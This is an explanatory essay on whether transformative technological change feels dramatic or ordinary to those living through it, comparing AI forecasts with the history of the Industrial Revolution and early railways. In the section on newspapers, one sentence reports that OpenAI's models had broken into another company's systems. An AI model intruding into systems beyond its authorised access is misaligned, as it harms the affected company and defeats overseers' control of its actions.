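# Whether people living through transformative technological change find it dramatic or ordinary

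## What it means for a change to be dramatic or mundane

Historians can say a good deal about how much the world was altered by very large technological changes such as the spread of farming, the invention of writing and the Industrial Revolution. How people experienced those changes is a separate question, and usually a harder one to answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given this question practical importance, because forecasters disagree about whether people now alive will experience AI as an upheaval or simply get used to it, as earlier generations got used to electric light.

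Two documents from 2025 predict enormous changes from AI, but one of them expects those changes to feel manageable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April, predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". It gave 2027 as the single most likely year for the decisive advance, though its median dates were somewhat later. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made claims nearly as large in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that by the mid-2030s it might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Yet he expects living through this to feel "impressive but manageable", because people soon get used to each advance. They marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, he wrote,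 and very soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. In his words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect.

Altman and *AI 2027* roughly agree about how much will happen and how soon, but they disagree about what it will be like to live through. Because Altman sounds calm and *AI 2027* sounds alarmed, readers can mistake this for a disagreement about how powerful AI will become.

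### Size, speed and feeling

The size of a change is the difference between the world before it and the world after it, whether or not anyone notices. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes three levels of transformative AI. At the top level, AI would radically change the metrics of human progress and well-being, or reverse social trends that people had thought practically irreversible. The paper equates this level with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Transformative technological change in the strict sense is change on that scale, whatever its speed. A historian could apply this definition centuries later with figures for lifespan and output per head, without knowing how anyone felt.

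Speed is less simple because it depends on which stage of the change is being measured. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Diffusion, the spread of the technology through a whole population or economy, can lag far behind the invention.

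Altman has described the early stages as fast and the later ones as slow. In July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now in the singularity", as The Indian Express reported in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity* (2026). A month later, in an interview that the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he conceded that he had overestimated how fast AI would change the world. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected a quick shake-up of the software industry, but he underestimated the inertia of firms and people, including, he said, his own. Even with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, he still opened his emails, copied and pasted, and kept to-do lists much as he had for twenty years. The two remarks are compatible if the first concerns what AI can do and the second concerns what people do with it. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument,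 also notes in passing that what counts as a slow timeline has changed.

A change feels dramatic if the people living through it experience it as a break in their lives. This feeling includes at least noticing the change and being shaken by it. Someone may do the first without the second, seeing clearly that the world is changing but finding it merely interesting. The surviving evidence of how people felt in the past is mostly their remarks, so the table below sorts changes by size and by how much people remarked on them.

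| | Much remarked on at the time | Little remarked on at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Large change** | Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Writing, from about 3200 BCE |
| **Small change** | The "Y2K" computer-date scare of the late 1990s | Push-button telephones replacing dial telephones |

Each of these placements can be disputed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists both writing and nuclear weapons among the events that came closest to a true break in history. It notes that nuclear weapons brought a risk on the scale of civilisation while the typical person's life went on under deterrence and treaties. Anyone who measures size by daily routine alone would therefore move them down a row. Writing took centuries to spread. The earliest tablets from Mesopotamia are mostly bookkeeping records, and nobody left a description of what it was like to see writing arrive. The lack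 of descriptions is only weak evidence of indifference, because people did not use writing to record their impressions until later.

The Y2K scare arose from a fault in how computers stored dates. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* recalls predictions of a "computer-induced apocalypse" over a problem with identifiable causes and practical repairs. Little went wrong after a great deal of repair work, so the worry may have been reasonable, but the amount of talk was still a poor guide to how much daily life would change.

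The table leaves out speed because a fast or slow change could fall in any of the four cells. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Threads, Meta's social app, at first grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster but ended up as "something of a dud".

### AGI, takeoff, singularity and absorption

Several common terms in AI forecasting combine size and speed, or slide from what a machine can do to what happens to society.

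Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at human level. Definitions vary, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not know, even afterwards, whether anyone had built it. The term describes a machine's abilities, so a company could have AGI in a laboratory while the world outside went on as before, at least for a while. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.

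"Takeoff" can mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or the period in which AI's economic effects surge. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", he mostly cited evidence of the first kind, such as scientists who reported being two or three times more productive and AI tools that help to build better AI. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, answered with evidence of the second kind, that broad economic data, firms' adoption of AI and the behaviour of financial and prediction markets showed no sign of a short timeline. Both could have been right in 2025, because the first kind of takeoff can start before the second.

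In its main sense, a singularity is a technological change so large or so fast that nobody living before it can predict life after it. Some authors use the word only for a shift to a new, faster rate of growth. The name comes from the study of black holes, where the known laws of physics stop applying. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word in the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted the singularity would come in about 2045, as Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* recounts. Both imagined AI that improves itself faster than people can understand or control.

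The mechanism in Vinge's stories is the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good envisioned, in which AI makes itself smarter at an ever faster rate. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the blog Noahpinion, questions whether anyone could distinguish such an explosion from the progress already under way. According to the post, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems too hard for any human mathematician in three years, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

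Altman's use of "singularity" doesn't fit Vinge's definition well. Vinge's singularity has no timetable for what comes after it, but Altman offered a schedule, with novel insights from AI likely in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, and he described the whole process as "one smooth curve". His other phrase from physics, "we are past the event horizon", fits his account better. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, and under general relativity someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it.

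Absorption is the process by which a new technology becomes part of ordinary life and people stop remarking on it. Makrehchi uses the same word for how institutions cope with new technology. In his "socioeconomic absorption test", AI counts as continuous with earlier technologies if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, and discontinuity becomes more likely if AI overwhelms them within months. The two kinds of absorption can happen at different speeds. For example, a household may stop noticing its chatbot long before any court decides who is liable for its mistakes.

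### The slow-change, quiet-change and rupture views

On the slow-change view, AI's effects will be limited or will take decades to spread, so life will stay recognisable. Its best-known defenders, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" and think superintelligence is incoherent as most people conceive of it. When the *AI 2027* forecasters ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will look pretty much like 2025.

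Altman holds the quiet-change view, that the effects will be very large but people will find them ordinary as they arrive. Unlike the slow-change view, it depends on a claim about psychology.

The rupture view is that the effects will be very large and will come fast enough for people to feel a break. *AI 2027* presents this view, and so does Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. He wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that nearly every field could speed up "beyond what humans can understand or monitor" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). People cannot easily get used to something too fast to follow, so a claim about how fast change will come can also be a claim about how it will feel.

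People often confuse the slow-change view with the quiet-change view, since both are reassuring about the next few years. The *Faster, Please!* post shows how naturally this happens. Its writer sympathises with Altman's "gentle" thesis because important technologies have historically taken a while to raise productivity. But slow diffusion is a reason to doubt Altman's timetable. It lends no support to the idea that a huge change, arriving on that timetable, would feel gentle. (The same post warns that Altman is hardly disinterested, and reads his essay as an answer to public anxiety and to the job-loss warnings of Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic.)

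The word "normal" has hidden a real disagreement about the size of the change. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Prospect, a British magazine, points out that people think of the world in terms of before and after those inventions. That is a substantial change, but it falls well short of a world in which machines surpass people at everything and physics is finished in a year. Readers have still had trouble telling how much change the view implies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that its own reading overestimates the transformation implied, and calls "normal" the wrong word if the view allows for AGI-like systems within a few decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on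 whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and that slow change in the labour market does not settle whether it will.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a slow change, yet they write that its adoption "feels like a tsunami" in a way that the personal computer and the internet never did. This is close to the opposite of Altman's view, which is that the change will be fast but feel manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, the tendency to find the present change bigger than past ones that people have already adapted to, but later decided that the bias explained at most a small part of it. Someone who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s had usually waited years for the price of a computer to fall and had practised at work or at a friend's house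 in the meantime. A new AI capability reaches millions of users at once, and each of them has to decide repeatedly whether to adopt it, even if the answer is nearly always no.

### Whose experience, and what can record it

"People at the time" is too broad a group for most claims about how a change felt. Experts see a technology early and may be excited or frightened by things the public has never encountered. In a Pew Research Center survey cited in the *Faster, Please!* post, 17 percent of Americans took a positive view of AI, compared with 56 percent of experts. The people a technology displaces are an even smaller group, and an average can hide how they feel. Altman writes in consecutive sentences that people can adapt to almost anything and that whole classes of jobs will go away, and both claims may be true of different people.

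Children born after a change never feel it. Altman imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would see modern jobs as fake, and that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us but will feel important to the people who do them. That is plausible for the farmer's distant descendants, but we can infer little from it about how the change feels to the generation that has to give up the farm.

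The surviving records represent some of these groups better than others. A diary records a reaction on the day, before its writer knows how things turned out. But keeping one takes literacy and spare time, which displaced workers often lacked. Diarists also tend to write down what stands out, so if a diary never mentions a machine, its writer may never have come across it, or may have seen it too often to think it worth mentioning.

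Newspapers have a wider reach and depend on events. Sam Altman holds that the advance of AI has had no single defining moment, which gives reporters little to report. It became a story when he said that the singularity had arrived, days after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentioned the break-in just below the headline. A historian who counted headlines would find a spike in July 2026 and might wrongly infer that the technology had advanced suddenly that month.

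Polls can reach people who don't keep diaries or appear in the news, and repeating the same question over years can show a shift that no individual would report. But polls go back only about ninety years, and they cover only what pollsters thought to ask. The Pew figures measure whether people think well of AI, and someone can dislike AI intensely without having noticed any change in daily life.

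Prices are useful because people back them with money, but each one concerns something narrow. After Altman's announcement in July 2026, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. That price concerns only an announcement, which a company might make early for publicity or delay for legal reasons. Share prices are even harder to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reported that Wang issued his warning in the same week that the Nasdaq index lost all its gains for the year. Investors may have disbelieved him, but they may equally have believed him and doubted that the listed companies would keep the profits, or they may have been thinking about interest rates.

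Economic theories record what well-informed people thought possible. Several classical economists lived through the start of sustained growth in industrialising Britain, yet wrote theories that left no room for it. This is good evidence that they missed the change as a whole, but weak evidence of what a weaver noticed when a mill opened nearby.

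## What people in Britain noticed during the Industrial Revolution

Popular accounts often say that nobody noticed the Industrial Revolution while it was happening. They usually cite the leading classical economists, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who published their main books between 1776 and 1817, as Britain was becoming the first industrial economy. In the 1940s the economist Joseph Schumpeter scorned Malthus and Ricardo for living "at the threshold of the most spectacular economic development ever witnessed" and seeing only a struggle for bread. The blog post *Classical economists did not notice the leap while it was happening* (2012) repeats his criticism.

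The claim is roughly true of those economists but wrong about many other people. Weavers, poets, members of Parliament and foreign travellers all remarked on the machines and the mill towns, often with alarm. But very few of them foresaw the larger change, that incomes would keep rising from one generation to the next.

### Why the economists ruled out lasting growth

The historian E. A. Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003) sets out the economists' argument that growth could not last. Production needs labour, capital (tools, buildings and stocks of goods) and land. Labour and capital can grow, but the amount of land is fixed. Land supplied food, wool, cotton, leather and timber, and in effect metals too, because smelters burned charcoal made from wood. A growing economy therefore had to get more out of its land every year.

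Farmers could do this by ploughing poorer soil, or by putting more labour and money into the soil they already used. Ricardo expected each further worker or pound to bring in less than the one before, which economists call the law of diminishing returns. This puts pressure on both wages and profits. Higher wages could not help workers for long, because they encouraged larger families. Malthus had argued in 1798 that population keeps doubling if nothing checks it, while the food supply grows at best by a steady amount. The process ends in the stationary state, in which the economy has stopped growing and most people are poor. Smith described it as the condition of a country that has acquired its "full complement of riches".

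Smith thought Holland, the richest country he knew of, had nearly reached the limit of its growth. He judged this by interest rates, since lenders accept less when good investments run short. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and the English government at 3, which suggested that England was approaching the same limit but was further from it. Holland was also more urban. By 1700 about a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, a share that England had still not reached in 1800. Then the Dutch urban share fell and growth stalled, as Smith predicted England's growth would.

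Coal invalidated the argument because it supplied energy without taking up farmland. Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from recent plant growth, as food for workers, fodder for horses and oxen, and wood for heat, so land used to grow fuel could not grow grain. Coal comes from plants that grew some 300 million years ago. Wrigley cites a rule of thumb from another historian, R. P. Sieferle, that burning one ton of coal a year frees one hectare of land from growing firewood. In the early nineteenth century, British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year. By Sieferle's rule, replacing that coal with firewood would have taken 20 million hectares of woodland, nearly the area of Great Britain. Coal at first provided only heat, but once steam engines could turn heat into motion, it could also replace draught animals and free the land that fed them.

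The switch to coal was well advanced when the economists wrote. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, Wrigley reports that coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, 79 percent a hundred years later and 92 percent in the 1850s. So when Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature "have limited the productive powers of the land", England and Wales already got about four-fifths of their energy from coal.

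Ricardo understandably overlooked coal's growing share of Britain's energy. That share had been rising slowly since Tudor times, and most people thought of coal as a cheap, dirty substitute for firewood. Physicists did not work out the modern concept of energy until the mid-nineteenth century, so Ricardo had no common measure for a horse, a log and a lump of coal. When the economist W. S. Jevons did put coal at the centre of Britain's prosperity, in 1865, he worried that it would run out.

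### How slowly incomes rose

The economists' failure looked stranger in the 1960s than it does now. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which British output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, an increase that people living through it ought to have noticed. In 1985 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated much slower growth per head, at 0.01 percent a year for 1760–80, 0.35 percent for 1780–1801 and 0.52 percent for 1801–31. Wrigley calculates that this amounts to a rise of 29 percent over the seven decades, though compounding the three rounded rates gives closer to 26.

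Older figures were misleading partly because they gave too much weight to a few spectacular industries. An influential 1955 index of industrial output had data for only 56 percent of industry. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010) explains that its compiler scaled up the industries he could measure to stand for the rest. This gave cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than other industries, about double their true weight. Someone who judged the whole economy from a visit to Manchester would also have given the fast-growing industries too much weight.

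Later estimates have stayed low. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts used new annual data to estimate that output per worker grew by 0.43 percent a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92 percent from 1830 to 1860. In *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), Broadberry puts growth per head at 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870. Crafts estimates that steam power added only about 0.02 percent a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

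Researchers still disagree about when the pace of growth changed. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no trend growth per person before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that productivity grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860, which is more consistent with a change during the Industrial Revolution itself.

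Historians disagree more about wages. Between 1780 and 1840 the average worker's earnings, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 12 percent according to one widely used series, 35 percent according to another and 46.5 percent according to a third. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two higher ones. The choice matters less for what people could notice, because even a 46.5 percent rise over sixty years is only 0.64 percent a year.

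The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson raised a more basic objection to all these figures in 1992. They argued that national averages hide real upheavals in work and family life, and that they measure small workshops and services badly. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, complained that the statisticians ignored contemporary testimony unless they could turn it into numbers. These are fair criticisms of anyone who uses growth rates to show that little happened. But growth rates are still the right evidence for the narrower question of whether a person could have felt average income rising.

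At 0.4 percent a year, income rises by about 13 percent in thirty years. Suppose a labourer earned ten shillings a week and his pay followed that trend. After a year he would have an extra halfpenny a week. After thirty years, most of a working life, he would earn about eleven shillings and threepence.

Food prices moved far more than this. The official average price of wheat in England and Wales rose from about 52 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in 1798 to almost 120 in 1801, and was back below 60 in 1803. If a family spent two-fifths of its income on bread and the price of bread doubled, it needed 40 percent more money to live as it had before. Growth of 0.4 percent a year takes about 84 years to add up to 40 percent. A family that lived through 1800 and 1801 would have had much more reason to think about the harvest than about long-term growth.

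Wages in particular trades could swing just as sharply. Handloom weavers did well at first because new spinning machines gave them plenty of cheap yarn. Crafts reports that their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830 as power looms took over their work. A weaver born in 1780 would have seen his trade prosper and then decline, and he could not have told from his own wages that the country was slowly getting richer.

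Population growth also hid the change. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year, but the older economy could support only a little under 0.5 percent without wages falling. By 1820 there were about 35 percent more people than that lower rate would have produced. Crafts calculates that these extra people should have pushed real wages down by about a quarter, based on how wages had responded to population in earlier centuries. Wages rose slightly instead, but the people who benefited could not see the fall they had been spared.

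### What the economists could have known

The table shows Crafts's figures, with 1770 set to 100, alongside four major works of economics. Each figure is a five-year average, which smooths out crises like that of 1800. The fourth work is by John Stuart Mill, the dominant British economist of the mid-nineteenth century.

| Around | Output per worker | Real earnings | Published near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
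| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 | Smith, *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) |
| 1790 | 104.2 | 109.3 | |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | Malthus, *Essay on Population* (1798) |
| 1810 | 118.7 | 109.6 | |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | Ricardo, *Principles* (1817) |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | Mill, *Principles* (1848) |

Malthus published in the middle of two decades when earnings hardly changed, and Ricardo in a decade when output per worker fell slightly. Smith had even less evidence of growth if Crafts's older estimate is right that output per head did not change from 1760 to 1780. Nobody compiled these figures until much later, but if all three had seen them, they would have found little to contradict their theory.

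In a later chapter, *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley credits these economists with explaining how larger markets, specialised work and better transport raise productivity, and with knowing that England had advanced a long way in the previous two centuries. Ricardo accepted that better machinery and better farming could hold off the fall in profits from time to time. But the economists explicitly denied that unlimited growth was possible, so Wrigley rejects the view of some readers that their work contains a theory of it.

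The economists' theory also allowed growth to continue for quite a while before it stopped, which makes it harder to argue that they were blind to what was happening. Wrigley argues that the key feature of the Industrial Revolution lay "less in an acceleration in growth than in the absence of any deceleration". Broadberry makes the related point that Britain pulled ahead less by growing faster in good years than by having fewer and milder bad ones. An economist who saw growth continuing in 1817 could reasonably have said that the slowdown had not come yet.

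The defence works less well for Mill. By 1848 output per worker had been rising fairly quickly for two decades. Mill was less gloomy than Ricardo, but he still thought that diminishing returns from the land must eventually hold back manufacturing too.

### Machines, mills and distress

People with no theory of growth still noticed industrial change. In 1811 stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Cloth-finishers in Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire then began attacking machines too, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime.

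It is less clear how far the Luddites were responding to new technology. The Yorkshire cloth finishers faced machines that could do their jobs, but the Nottinghamshire knitters had used frames for generations. They mainly objected to employers using the frames to make shoddy stockings at low rates of pay. Bread was also very expensive in 1812, and the war with France had damaged the export trade. Machine-breaking is strong evidence that people were angry, but it doesn't show that they thought they were living through a new age.

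The "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines, are better evidence of how people reacted to machinery. Crafts cites research that links the riots to the spread of the machines, which took away many labourers' winter earnings. The labourers understood what the machines were doing to them, but had no particular reason to ask how machines in general would affect their grandchildren's incomes.

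In William Wordsworth's *The Excursion* (1814), a long poem about rural life, a character says he has lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation" rise in the country. He is disturbed by the changes he describes, which include villages growing into smoky towns and a mill where one shift of workers replaces another at nightfall.

In 1829, a year before the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened, Thomas Carlyle's essay "Signs of the Times" called the period the "Mechanical Age". Carlyle wrote of the shuttle dropping from the weaver's hand into "iron fingers". He saw that the same amount of labour could now feed, clothe and house people much better, and that wealth was growing while the gap between rich and poor widened. He was arguably more perceptive than Ricardo about productive power. But he worried most that people were coming to think mechanically about religion, education and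 politics, and he did not say whether the increase in wealth would last.

Foreigners often saw Britain more clearly than residents did because they could compare it with other places. Nikolai Korsakov, a young Russian officer, toured the industrial districts in the 1770s and became convinced that British technology could help Russia to a glorious future. Around the same time, Smith was writing that Britain would eventually run out of room to grow. Alexis de Tocqueville visited Manchester in 1835 and was struck by how much wealth flowed from such a foul place. British travellers also noticed the contrast abroad. Wrigley notes that the English agricultural writer Arthur Young, travelling in France in the late 1780s, kept remarking that houses had no glass in their windows. Cheap coal had made window glass ordinary in England.

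Well-informed people in Britain argued about machinery for decades. Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early computing machines, wrote admiringly about factories in 1832, as did the chemist Andrew Ure in 1835. Peter Gaskell, whose work later critics drew on heavily, wrote in 1833 that steam-driven machinery had brought about one of the "most striking revolutions ever produced" in the condition of a large part of a nation. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited every class, but in a chapter added to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*, he changed his mind and conceded that workers who feared machines were often right.

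Ricardo's chapter on machinery counts against the claim that economists did not notice the Industrial Revolution. He paid close enough attention to machinery to reverse his published opinion of it, yet he still expected the economy to reach a stationary state, in which growth would stop. Most of the debate was about who would gain and who would lose from the machines, so people could take part in it for years without asking whether growth would end.

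At least one writer expected improvement to continue, and his forecast was close to right. In an essay of 1830, the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay imagined Britain in 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than in his own time, and with machines in every house that had not yet been invented. He added that if he prophesied this, "many people would think us insane". Wrigley dates the full recognition of lasting growth to the generation of Karl Marx, whose main works came out from the late 1840s onwards. Macaulay wrote earlier, though his remark suggests that he did not expect many readers to agree. He had no better theory than Ricardo's, but he looked at several centuries of improvement and saw no reason for it to stop.

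### What working people wrote about their own lives

For *Liberty's Dawn* (2013), the historian Emma Griffin read 350 autobiographies by people who worked, or had once worked, in the industrial economy. These writers knew industrial work firsthand, while poets and politicians could watch the mills from a distance. The earliest autobiographies date from the late eighteenth century, and many of the writers never meant to publish. A sympathetic review on Econlib, an economics site, quotes the book at length.

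Many of these writers believed their lives had got better. Industrial districts offered steadier work, which let couples marry younger than they could on a farm labourer's uncertain wages. Above all, there was more to eat. Griffin writes that industrialisation had "remarkable power to put food on the table", and that this mattered most to the first generation, who had gone hungry as children and expected their own children to go hungry too. She accepts that the gains were small for most families, but thinks they were enough to free wage-earners from the submission that poverty had forced on them.

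Individual incomes could change dramatically while the national average barely moved, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the flat earnings in Crafts's table. Someone who left casual farm work for a regular mill job could gain more in a month than the average worker gained in decades, while people like the handloom weavers could lose heavily. Most people made no such move into industry. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers.

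The autobiographies are also an uneven sample, because they are only the ones that people happened to write and others happened to keep. Men wrote most of them. A reader commenting on the Econlib review objected that the writers may have had more time and money to spare than other workers. The reviewer replied that between half and two-thirds of the writers remained manual workers all their lives, and that many wrote poor English. This reasonably answers the suspicion that Griffin had collected only success stories, but it does less to address the worry that the sample leaves out people who died young or had nothing they wanted to remember.

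Autobiographers usually compare childhood with old age, which makes slow change easier to see but colours their accounts with hindsight. The review ends with Noah Cooke, a weaver and poet, who wrote in 1876 that the working class "never had better times than now". By then Britain had had more than forty years of much faster growth, so his remark is weak evidence of how things felt in 1810. Griffin herself stressed in a later textbook that working-class experiences were "not uniform" and depended on sex, age and occupation.

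### How the Industrial Revolution got its name

Wrigley treats the late spread of the term "industrial revolution" as indirect evidence that contemporaries did not see the change for what it was. Coleman's history of the term gives reasons to doubt this.

French writers were the first to use the phrase "industrial revolution". In the 1820s and 1830s they began to compare the changes machines were making to manufacturing in towns such as Rouen with France's political revolutions of 1789 and 1830, mostly as a figure of speech. In 1837 the economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England, and two years later a Belgian, Natalis Briavoinne, devoted a chapter to it.

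Friedrich Engels turned the phrase "industrial revolution" into the name of a historic event. He arrived in England in 1842 to work for his father's firm in Manchester. In articles of 1844 and in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), he argued that the industrial revolution had created the modern working class, and that it mattered as much to England as the political revolution had to France. He wrote in German, and none of the English authors he relied on used the term. In one sentence of the book he came close to the view that the change was quiet, calling England the classic ground of this upheaval, which was "the mightier the more quietly it went on".

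English writers had the idea of an industrial revolution for decades before they had the term. Gaskell wrote of revolutions in 1833, and in 1835 Edward Baines, a historian of the cotton trade, said that the new textile machines had changed manufacturing as much as printing had changed literature. Coleman thinks the term was slow to appear partly because of what the two words meant. After 1789 "revolution" suggested violence and foreigners, while "industry" still usually meant hard work, so the words did not combine naturally. Mill wrote in 1848 that opening up foreign trade could sometimes work "a complete industrial revolution", but later toned this down to "a sort of industrial revolution". Historical periods also tend to get their names late, for reasons that the philosopher Arthur Danto explored. The missing term is therefore poor evidence that people had missed the change.

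The timing of the name "Industrial Revolution" fits the growth figures rather well. On Crafts's numbers, real earnings rose by only 14 percent in the sixty years to 1830, then by 11 percent in the 1830s and 17 percent in the 1840s. Blanqui, Briavoinne and Engels were writing as the trend became large enough for people to feel. Engels saw mainly misery, and he was right about the handloom weavers, whose number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

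The name "Industrial Revolution" became established in English only in the 1880s. The Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject in 1881 and 1882, and his lectures were published posthumously in 1884. The socialist H. M. Hyndman had brought Engels's usage into English in 1883, and a translation of Engels's own book followed in 1887. Both Toynbee and Engels described a sudden catastrophe in a rural, almost medieval England in the late eighteenth century. Economic historians have since looked for that sudden break in the national figures and mostly failed to find it. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the recent research and finds a gradual acceleration with no "take-off". Modern surprise that people failed to notice the Industrial Revolution probably comes partly from imagining that they lived through the event Toynbee described.

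## How inventions went from public events to household routine

Average incomes in Britain rose too slowly during the Industrial Revolution for most people to feel the change, but some of the machines caused a sensation as soon as the public saw them, as did several later inventions. Crowds gathered to see the first railways and electric street lamps, and a generation or two later most people took both for granted. Synthetic fertiliser never drew crowds, though it now helps to feed about half the world.

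### Early railways

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to run regular steam passenger trains between two large towns, opened on 15 September 1830. Three weeks earlier the actress Fanny Kemble, who was twenty, took a trial ride and soon described it in a letter to a friend, as The Marginalian (2016) recounts. She wrote that with her eyes closed she felt as if she were flying, and that she felt no fear. On the opening day, a locomotive ran over William Huskisson, a member of Parliament, in front of the other guests, and he died that evening.

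Early English trains averaged 20 to 30 miles an hour, about three times the speed of a stagecoach, according to historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch's *Railroad Space and Railroad Time*. People talked as though the country had shrunk, and usually called this the "annihilation of space and time". In 1839 a writer in the *Quarterly Review* imagined railways all over England and compared the result to the whole population moving its chairs closer to the fireside of the capital.

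Schivelbusch thinks this language described a real disorientation. Coach passengers had learned to judge distance by how long a journey took, and they travelled slowly enough to take in the landscape. Trains cut travel time by two-thirds and rushed passengers past everything between stations, so their old sense of distance no longer worked. If he is right, the disorientation should have faded as people who grew up with trains replaced those who grew up with coaches.

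Schivelbusch's examples fit this. When lines from Paris to Rouen and Orléans opened in 1843, the German poet Heinrich Heine wrote of a "tremendous foreboding" and compared railways to gunpowder and printing. About thirty years later another poet, Stéphane Mallarmé, described Parisians travelling south for the winter as calm and self-absorbed, paying no attention to the landscape. Two poets are a small sample, though, and writing for newspaper readers may have encouraged Heine to find the occasion momentous.

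For some passengers the novelty wore off much sooner. London had no railway until 1836, but by 1850 the science writer Dionysius Lardner was reporting that people who worked in the centre of the city quite often lived 15 or 20 miles away and went home by train in the evening.

American diaries show the same person reacting to fast travel in different ways. The New Yorker Philip Hone, by then an old man, complained in 1844 that "this world is going on too fast" and longed for the days of six miles an hour. Fifteen months later he marvelled that trains and a steamboat had brought news from Boston in about seven hours. George Templeton Strong, at nineteen, compared a train at night to a gigantic dragon with obvious enjoyment. In another entry, he remembered a trip on the Long Island Railroad for its smoke, its cinders and his headache. American Heritage's *When Our Ancestors Became Us* quotes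 all four entries.

Not everyone who disliked railways was old or uncomfortable. Ralph Harrington's *The Neuroses of the Railway* finds that most of the early opposition shared a sense that railways were "fundamentally unnatural". Critics thought railways would harm the countryside and its communities, and some worried about what the speed would do to the human body.

### The Railway Mania

Investors in Britain reacted more strongly than passengers did. Parliament had to approve each new line, so the mileage it authorised is a rough measure of the excitement. It authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Approvals then collapsed to just 8 miles in 1850. Construction peaked in 1847, when investors spent about £44 million on railways, close to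 the national government's whole budget of about £50 million. Odlyzko notes elsewhere that about twice as many labourers were building railways that year as there were soldiers in the British Army.

People knew at the time that something unusual was happening. In September 1845 *The Times* printed a comic verse that opened "Not yet the railway mania flags" (reproduced in The Property Chronicle's *Media and the British Railway Mania of the 1840s*, 2019).

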